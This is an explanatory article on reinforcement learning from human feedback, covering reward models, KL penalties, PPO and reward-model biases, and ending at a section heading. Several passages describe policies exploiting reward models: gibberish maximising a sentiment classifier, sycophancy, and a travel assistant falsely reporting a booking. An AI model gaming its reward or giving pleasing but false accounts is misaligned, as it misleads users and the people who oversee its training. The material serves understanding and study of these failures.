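# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it keeps language fluent, and what goes wrong when the users being served give the feedback

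## How training on human preferences works, and who gives the feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare replies to the same input and pick the best one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. Developers began using the method for general-purpose assistants in 2022, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, released that November, made it widely known.

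### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "purple" a tiny one. To produce a reply, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with new probabilities until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a rule that gives each possible reply to an input a probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) calls this rule a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions, giving each a number called a reward, and making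 the actions that earned high rewards more probable. In RLHF, the action is normally the whole reply, with one reward given at the end.

Before a language model is trained on human preferences, it goes through pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which writes readable text about nearly anything but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the rights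 of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The difference comes from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect inputs with good replies to them, and the model continues to train on predicting the next token, but only on these examples. This is enough to make a model that only continued text start answering. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from harmless ones, such as a different synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating the bad examples in the collection as well as the good ones.

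Recognising a good output is easier than specifying one, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the whole approach of training on human preferences to this gap. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, counted a summary as good if it faithfully conveyed the original post to someone who would read only the summary. A person can apply that standard in a minute, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person, and critics had long complained that its scores track human opinion poorly. Lambert adds that recognising a good answer is also much easier than producing one, so raters can judge work that they could not have done themselves. The argument holds only if the rater can see whatever makes the answer good.

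### The loop

The summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues shows the steps in a simple form. They began with a model that had been fine-tuned, using supervised learning, on Reddit posts and the summaries their posters had written. They trained one copy of this model, called the policy, and kept another copy frozen as a reference model, against which they compared the policy throughout training.

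For each post, the researchers gathered several summaries from the current policy, the starting model and other sources, including the poster's own summary. They sent these in pairs to people who read the post and chose the better summary, a choice called a comparison. Ziegler and colleagues had shown four candidates at a time, since most of the work lies in reading the input. A comparison records only which summary the person judged better, so if both contain a mistake, the one with the smaller mistake wins and is used in training as the good example.

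The researchers then used the comparisons to train a reward model to score the summaries people chose higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model was another copy of the language model, altered to read a post and a summary and output a single number. The next stage needed no new human feedback. The policy wrote summaries of many posts, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The algorithm also subtracted a KL penalty from the score to discourage the policy from moving away from the reference model.

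A reward model is useful because training involves far more replies than people judge. Ziegler and colleagues' policies produced two million trial replies in a training run, while their summarisation models drew on about 60,000 human judgements and their simplest tasks on 5,000. Nearly every reward was therefore the reward model's prediction of what a person would have said. These predictions are best for text that resembles what the raters saw, and the policy's writing resembles it less and less as training goes on. Researchers therefore draw new replies from the changed policy, collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and continue training. In their summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues refitted it 19 times while the policy trained. Stiennon and colleagues instead worked in large batches, which gave them more control over the quality of the judgements.

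### Fluency, truth and usefulness

Fluency is how grammatical, coherent and natural a text is, regardless of whether it is true or useful. The sentence "Your room is reserved and you can cancel without charge until the 12th" is equally fluent whether or not the room exists.

Raters can judge these qualities separately when asked to. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries on separate scales for coherence (how easily the summary reads on its own), accuracy (whether its statements appear in the post) and coverage (how much of the post's important content it includes). Only coherence is close to fluency, and raters can judge it without reading the post. A comparison records only which summary a person preferred, not whether they preferred it for its fluency or its accuracy. Base models already write fluently before any human feedback, so a fluent assistant is weak evidence that the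 feedback worked.

### Who rates, who is served, and who lives with the result

Three roles matter in any such system: the person who rates a reply, the person whom the reply serves, and the person who bears its consequences. For example, a user asks a travel-booking assistant for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel room that she can cancel for free. The assistant searches the airline and hotel sites, fills in their forms, and tells her that she has a seat on the morning flight and a room with free cancellation. She sees that message but not the forms, and she will not arrive at the hotel for another three weeks.

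If the developer relies on paid raters, a rater reads the request and two candidate messages and picks the better one. The rater never meets the user. If the room turns out not to exist, the user, or the colleague she booked it for, has to deal with it, and nothing happens to the rater. But paid raters have time and written instructions, and the developer can check their work. Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. They were applying the researchers' standard on behalf of readers who had no say in it. This was workable for summaries of Reddit posts, because everything the raters needed to judge a summary was on the screen.

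With user feedback, the user and the rater are the same person. The traveller presses thumbs up or thumbs down, or simply keeps talking to the assistant or leaves, and the developer records what she does. She knows better than any hired rater what she wanted, and she has every reason to care. But she rates when the conversation ends, before the trip has begun, which makes this immediate feedback. Hindsight feedback would be her rating after the trip, or after somebody had shown her how it was going to turn out. Whether the room exists is a hidden outcome, meaning something that matters to her but that she cannot see when she rates. A paid rater reading the same message cannot see it either, so hiring a professional does not solve the problem. With user feedback, however, the person whom a pleasing but false message would mislead is also the person whose approval trains the model.

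Other arrangements fall between these. In an interface that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to collect early data, hired workers talked with the model and chose between two candidate replies as they went. Like users, they wrote the prompts and rated the answers, but they did not rely on the answers for plans of their own. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the same person should write the prompts and rate the answers, because someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the reply that agrees with it. Training on such choices encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

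Companies also combine the two kinds of rater in one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from the choices of trained annotators. Meta used models that predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone gives a thumbs up or continues the conversation within ten minutes, as a supplement, because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

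### From Atari games to assistants

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between short stretches of Atari play, and used that model to train programs to play the games. Lambert treats this work as the method's starting point. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, training a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries and used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method to instructions of every kind in 2022. Lambert reports that it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Anthropic was training early versions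 of Claude in a similar way. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used InstructGPT's methods with small changes in how it collected the data.

### The place of human preferences in training today

Human comparisons have since become one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer against a known solution or by running tests, and developers reward the model for passing. Where no such check exists, an AI model can judge replies in place of a human rater. It may compare two replies or grade one against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make the result depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

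Cost explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared what the same budget buys with each kind of data. They estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled example and one to two cents for one that AI models both wrote and labelled. They then trained three small open models on each kind, using a method that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which it levelled off. On general helpfulness, the best human data did not catch up until spending reached $13,000, when it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation, it never caught up. An AI judge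 decided which replies won, which could favour synthetic data, although on a small sample the judge agreed with two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but share the biases of the model that made them.

Large developers have moved away from standard RLHF at different speeds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a system without the usual reward model. Programs check the outputs that are easy to check, and the model being trained judges the rest, using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Anthropic has kept more of the older approach. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, ordinary RLHF data from chat conversations made up the vast majority of the alignment training behind its Claude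 4 models. Anthropic found this adequate for chat but inadequate once the models began to use tools and act on their own. It has since added documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, carefully written example conversations and a wider range of training situations. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced in part by ConductAtlas, still lists "preference selection" among the jobs that Anthropic gives to workers on data platforms.

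It is hard to say how much weight human comparisons carry overall, because companies do not publish the proportions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and criticizes how little they disclose. Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models. He thinks human preferences are now one stage of a longer process and have the most influence over tone, style and the many qualities of a reply that no program can check. The evidence seems to support him. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) also finds that human feedback is still central, and adds that most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term. Replacing the human rater with an AI judge does not make the feedback reflect longer-term interests. A judge that reads only the travel assistant's message has no more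 information about the hotel room than the traveller does, whereas a program can check the hotel's reservation system.

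## Turning comparisons into a reward model

To train a reward model, researchers need a formula that links its scores to the raters' choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual one in 1952, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) still treats it as standard.

### From a choice to a score

Stiennon and colleagues made their reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model. That layer normally converts a long list of internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. The new layer converts them into a single score. Its settings started out random, and the starting values affected the result, so they trained three to ten versions of each reward model and kept the one that best predicted choices held back from training.

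When a rater compares summaries A and B, call the reward model's scores for them r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model turns these into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on how much probability the model gave to the choice that the rater actually made:

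loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and its sigmoid is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would pick A. If the rater picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If she picked B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Either way, training raises the chosen summary's score relative to the other one. This change is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected summary, so it is large after a confident mistake and almost zero after a confident correct prediction. Here that probability is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 0.69 if she picked B.

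Over many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each summary. The gap between two summaries' scores therefore reflects how consistently raters prefer one to the other, rather than how much better it is. A trivial flaw that every rater notices produces a wider gap than a serious flaw that most raters miss.

Stiennon and colleagues describe a hard case from their data. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress because her mother had left when she was 14. The first summary mentioned her problems with the bridal party but also said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not written. The second was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Raters preferred the first by four to three. A reward model that matched this split exactly would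 score the inaccurate summary higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29.

### Why only differences count, and why raters compare

Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the difference nor the loss. Raters also compare only replies to the same input, so the general level of the scores can vary arbitrarily from one input to the next. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift that depends only on the prompt. If a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another post scores 1, that does not show that the first summary is better. Researchers set the zero point by convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the posters' own summaries averaged 0.

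Adding the same constant to the score of every reply to an input does no harm in training, because the policy chooses among replies to that one input. But the spread of the scores matters. Doubling every score doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL penalty.

Giving each reply a single score also forces the predictions to be consistent. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the two score gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6, so the model must predict that A beats C 83% of the time. Real raters might instead prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for coverage and C to A for brevity, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle.

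Ziegler and colleagues tried asking raters for scores from 1 to 10, which would seem simpler than using comparisons. But two good raters would often use different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to convert one person's numbers into another's. When many ratings fell on 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as raters got used to the changing policy. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers.

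Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other, but the loss uses only which summary they preferred. Low-confidence choices were less useful for training than confident ones, yet leaving them out still made the reward model worse.

### Choosing among four, and how often raters agree

Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four candidates and used a version of the loss that covers all of them:

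loss = −log [ e^r(chosen) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)) ]

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Adding two more summaries, with scores of 0 and −0.5, to the example above lowers the probability that a rater picks A from 0.69 to 0.52 and raises the loss when she does to 0.66. Her choice shows that she prefers A to each of the other three, but not how she would rank those three.

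How much a reward model can learn depends on how consistently people choose. Both teams measured this on summaries of Reddit posts:

| Who made the two choices | Best of four (2019) | Better of two (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 46% | 72% |
| A rater and a researcher | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
| Random choice | 25% | 50% |

The two columns use different scales, since two people choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs but only 25% of sets of four. A rough correction is to express agreement as a share of the distance from chance to full agreement. For raters and researchers, that share is 17% in 2019 and 54% in 2020. The comparison is still loose because some candidates are harder to tell apart than others. Within the 2020 column, the 72% comes from the whole training set, while the two figures below it come from summaries by a single model.

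The 2019 raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, although their rate of agreement with the researchers has a margin of error of five points. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary copied its sentences from the source, a quick way to confirm its accuracy. A reward model learns a shared habit like this as readily as the intended standard, and more data from the same raters makes it fit the habit more closely.

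Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, to help them notice more. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from oversights, although discussion can also produce agreement by itself. Using the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually paid for only one judgement per pair to cover more pairs.

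### When to collect the comparisons

The simplest schedule, offline collection, gathers every comparison before the policy starts to train, but the reward model is then never trained on the changed policy's writing. Ziegler and colleagues' online system instead collected judgements of the current policy's output throughout training, and paused training whenever too few had arrived. With 60,000 judgements for each method, raters preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The two schedules worked equally well for continuing stories in a given style.

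The online system was hard to run. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training stopped all three. By the time checks exposed a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting comparisons in large batches was the right compromise, and Stiennon and colleagues later did this. With this approach, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and researchers can take as long as they need to check the quality of each batch.

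New comparisons also become harder to judge as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with raters on 71% of pairs written by an early supervised model, but only 62% of pairs written by the policy after reinforcement learning. Raters also agreed less with each other, falling from 69% to about 60%, so the reward model's errors explain only part of the drop.

Some developers now skip training their own reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, but does not train on the human choices that come with them. A ready-made public reward model scores all the policy's replies. This costs far less, but no rater corrects the reward model as the policy changes.

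### What the summarisation reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would gain only about 3%. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human rater. On news articles, which it wasn't trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

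The researchers then tested the reward model on altered summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or lied, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also asked raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. The model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. The two versions were nearly identical, so shared words alone could not explain these results.

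Other tests showed that the reward models relied on shortcuts. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. When the improving edit made the summary longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time. A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, usually gave a summary a higher score if "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question often fits, so the model had probably learned to treat the question as a sign of a good summary. The larger model made this mistake much less often, but it did little better than chance at telling a post's title from the same title written twice.

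### Length bias and attempts to remove it

Later reward models are still sensitive to length, but some favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words instead of 171. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest of the five did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

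Fein and colleagues also found a bias against expressing uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it was hedged. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type to the features that can influence a score.

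Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model from Meta with a penalty for each token it wrote. Its replies became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice results did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. *Rufus-Air* uses a length penalty of the same linear form. The experiment doesn't show that its model had the same problems, but checking only the length of its replies would not reveal them.

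### What the score cannot contain

These biases are errors in predicting what raters want. Even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would omit whatever the raters did not perceive or weigh. In the travel assistant example, if raters choose the same message whether or not the hotel room exists, the score that minimizes the loss ignores whether it exists. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only make the estimate of those choices more precise. The network may have learned in pretraining that the hotel closed years ago, but using that information would make it worse at predicting the choices of raters who didn't know.

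When raters catch only some errors, the reward model learns to penalize the signs that exposed them, such as a misspelt hotel name or a price that is obviously too low. A message that contains the same error without such a sign keeps its high score.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen reply higher. How well accuracy predicts the result depends on how they use the scores.

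Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one good reply among four. For each question in several other tests, a language model wrote 16 answers and each reward model picked one. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of these picks (0.87). When the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, benchmark scores were useful only for identifying the weak ones. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies when they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on a different kind of prompt.

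Picking the best reply from a fixed set requires only the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores. It makes replies more likely when they score above the policy's average, so the training signal is weak if all the likely replies score nearly the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can then be arbitrarily slow even if the ranking is perfect. In their main experiment, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Accuracy still matters in a longer run, because the policy eventually exploits the errors of a less accurate model. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

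Some reward model errors are harmless or even useful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong score has hardly any effect if the policy almost never writes that reply. Scoring a mediocre reply too low can help. In one simulation, the best reply earned a reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one earned 0.8, and all others earned −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre reply for a long time. When the researchers cut that reply's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

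Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when the accuracy measure ignored errors they expected to be harmless. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the preferences of individual users, reports a similar correlation of 0.37 for reinforcement learning and finds that two comparable benchmarks did worse. The evidence is limited because Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used another reward model in place of human judges to decide which policies had improved. Still, the results consistently indicate that a high benchmark score is a poor reason to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward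 model to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

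## Optimising the model while keeping its language natural

Once the reward model is ready, training turns to the policy. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues had the algorithm raise the same quantity, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the input, y is the reply and r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The policy gives the reply probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it probability ρ(y|x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

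The logarithm is natural, so the penalty is measured in nats. If the policy is about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write a reply, the log ratio is 1 nat, and if it is ten times as likely, 2.3 nats. If the policy is less likely than the reference model to write a reply, the log ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. Averaged over the replies the policy writes, though, the log ratio is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every reply the same probability. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, ρ).

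A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of their log ratios. Programs usually apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A strange word is therefore penalised where it appears.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep trying different summaries instead of settling on one, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason in their story experiments. Their raters judged only style, picking the happiest or most vivid continuation, and they relied on the penalty to keep the text close enough to the reference model's to stay fluent, coherent and on topic.

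### How the algorithm changes the policy

Both teams used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the story experiments, training used about 2,000 batches of 1,024 continuations. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a reply. PPO makes a reply's tokens more likely if the reply earns more than expected and less likely if it earns less. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value function entirely separate from the policy, because its early updates could otherwise damage the language ability the policy had gained in pretraining.

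PPO goes over each batch several times, and each pass moves the policy further from the version that generated the replies. To keep these steps small, PPO stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. This limits the change per batch, but only the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point over the whole run. With the per-batch limit alone, a probability that grew by 20% per batch would be a thousand times larger after 38 batches.

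Choosing β is awkward because two runs with the same β can end at quite different divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. At 11 nats the error is 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but it is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays at 15 nats, β doubles in about 35 updates. The team set targets of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for vivid ones. For summaries it fixed β instead, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

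A penalty can appear in the code and still have no useful effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways of estimating the divergence from sampled replies. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward, as in the formula for R, pushes the policy in the right direction on average. Putting the same log ratio directly into the loss only adds noise, because probabilities must add up to one and so the pushes on different replies cancel out on average. A developer would still see a divergence reported, but the penalty would not limit it.

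### The best possible policy

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that earns the highest average R. For a single input, leave out x and write the average as a sum over all possible replies:

average R = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ρ(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

average R = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The terms ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) are not probabilities, because they don't add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each by it to get a proper policy:

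π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward replies.

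For any two replies A and B, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ρ(A) / ρ(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, 69 raters in 100 preferred summary A, which gave a score gap of 0.8. With β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of A over B by e^8, or about 3,000. If the reference model is equally likely to write either summary, the best policy almost never writes B, even though 31 raters in 100 preferred it.

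No program can list every possible reply to compute Z, so PPO only approaches this policy through sampling. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward in a small experiment. Their policy was still well short of it after two million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### When gibberish wins

Suppose an input has only three possible replies. The reference model writes a plain one with probability 0.6, a pleasing one with probability 0.3999 and a string of gibberish with probability 0.0001. The reward model gives them scores of 0, 2 and 6, so it badly overrates the gibberish. The formula gives these results:

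| β | Plain | Pleasing | Gibberish | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39.99% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 64.4% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 82.2% | 1.1% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 56.4% | 42.0% | 3.65 |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 9.20 |

At β = 1, the weights before dividing by Z are 0.6 for the plain reply, 0.3999 × e^2 ≈ 2.95 for the pleasing one and 0.0001 × e^6 ≈ 0.04 for the gibberish. At β = 0.25, the gibberish has a weight of 0.0001 × e^24, or about 2.6 million, compared with about 1,200 for the pleasing reply. Gibberish overtakes the pleasing reply when β falls below about 0.48, so the penalty protects fluency only if it is strong enough. The average score rises all the way down the table, from 0.8 to 6.0, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

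The reference model usually gives real gibberish a probability far below one in 10,000. The continuations in the story experiments were 24 tokens long. If the reference model gave each token of a nonsense continuation a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that always wrote that continuation would diverge from the reference model by 221 nats. With a target of 10 nats, the policy could write it only about one time in twenty. A short, ordinary phrase adds much less divergence, so the penalty does little to stop a policy from adding "What should I do?" to every summary, which one of the summarisation reward models tended to score highly.

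### What happened without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested this with an automatic reward in place of human judgements. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then rewarded the policy for story continuations that the classifier rated as positive. Without a penalty, the policy continued every opening shown in the paper with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average probability of 99.97% of being positive.

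They also tried an entropy bonus, a common alternative that rewards the policy for being unpredictable. The output varied a little more but was still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly", and scored just as highly. This happened because an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model gives every string the same probability, so ρ(y) disappears from the formula and ordinary English has no advantage over nonsense. In the three-reply example with β = 1, gibberish gets 98% of the probability with an entropy bonus and 1% with the KL penalty.

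The classifier had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, which did not require recognising nonsense. Reward models trained on people's choices have a similar gap, because raters mostly compare readable texts. In their experiments with the classifier, Ziegler and colleagues also found that letting the policy move further from the reference model raised the reward but made the text less natural. People's real preference for the text can start to fall well before it becomes gibberish, a problem called overoptimisation.

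### A bug that reversed the reward

The same team accidentally showed what the penalty does not protect. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was to train the policy on

−r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Training now pushed the policy towards the continuations that raters would like least, while the penalty still kept its language natural. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the line by pulling a cord.

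The text was fluent because ρ(y) does not depend on the reward. The penalty preserves the reference model's language but does not separately measure whether the content is good, so it offers little protection against bad content or false statements. In the travel example, saying that the room has free cancellation and saying that it does not are both ordinary English. If the reference model gives the false message a quarter of the true one's probability, their log ratios differ by log 4, or 1.4 nats. At β = 0.1, that difference is cancelled if the reward model scores the false message 0.14 higher.

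A strong enough penalty can even protect harmful replies, because it discourages pushing any reply far below its reference probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that developers who use a penalty must eventually give up some return (reward minus the penalty) to make bad outputs rarer. In its experiments, the penalty made a difference only when it was very strong, so this may be a minor problem at typical settings.

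### Melodies and molecules

The idea of penalising a generator for straying from its training data came to language models from music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating notes too often. They borrowed the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy.

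In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run, and training with the rules and the penalty cut this to almost zero. Another copy, trained on the rules alone with no term for the original network's probabilities, produced melodies to which the original network assigned about the same probability as notes picked at random. Listeners preferred all three versions of the new method to the original network, but they liked the version that stayed closest to the original less than the other two. Because staying close to a reference model also preserves its faults, that version's melodies still contained runs of repeated notes.

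A second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, showed the opposite weakness. The network scored well by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues had to add rules against both. Even then, it tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and the average score for resembling drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The reward favoured these molecules, and so did the reference model, because carbon was already very common in the training data. The KL penalty therefore barely discouraged them. Jaques and others applied the method to dialogue in 2019, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from this work.

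### Mixing in ordinary text

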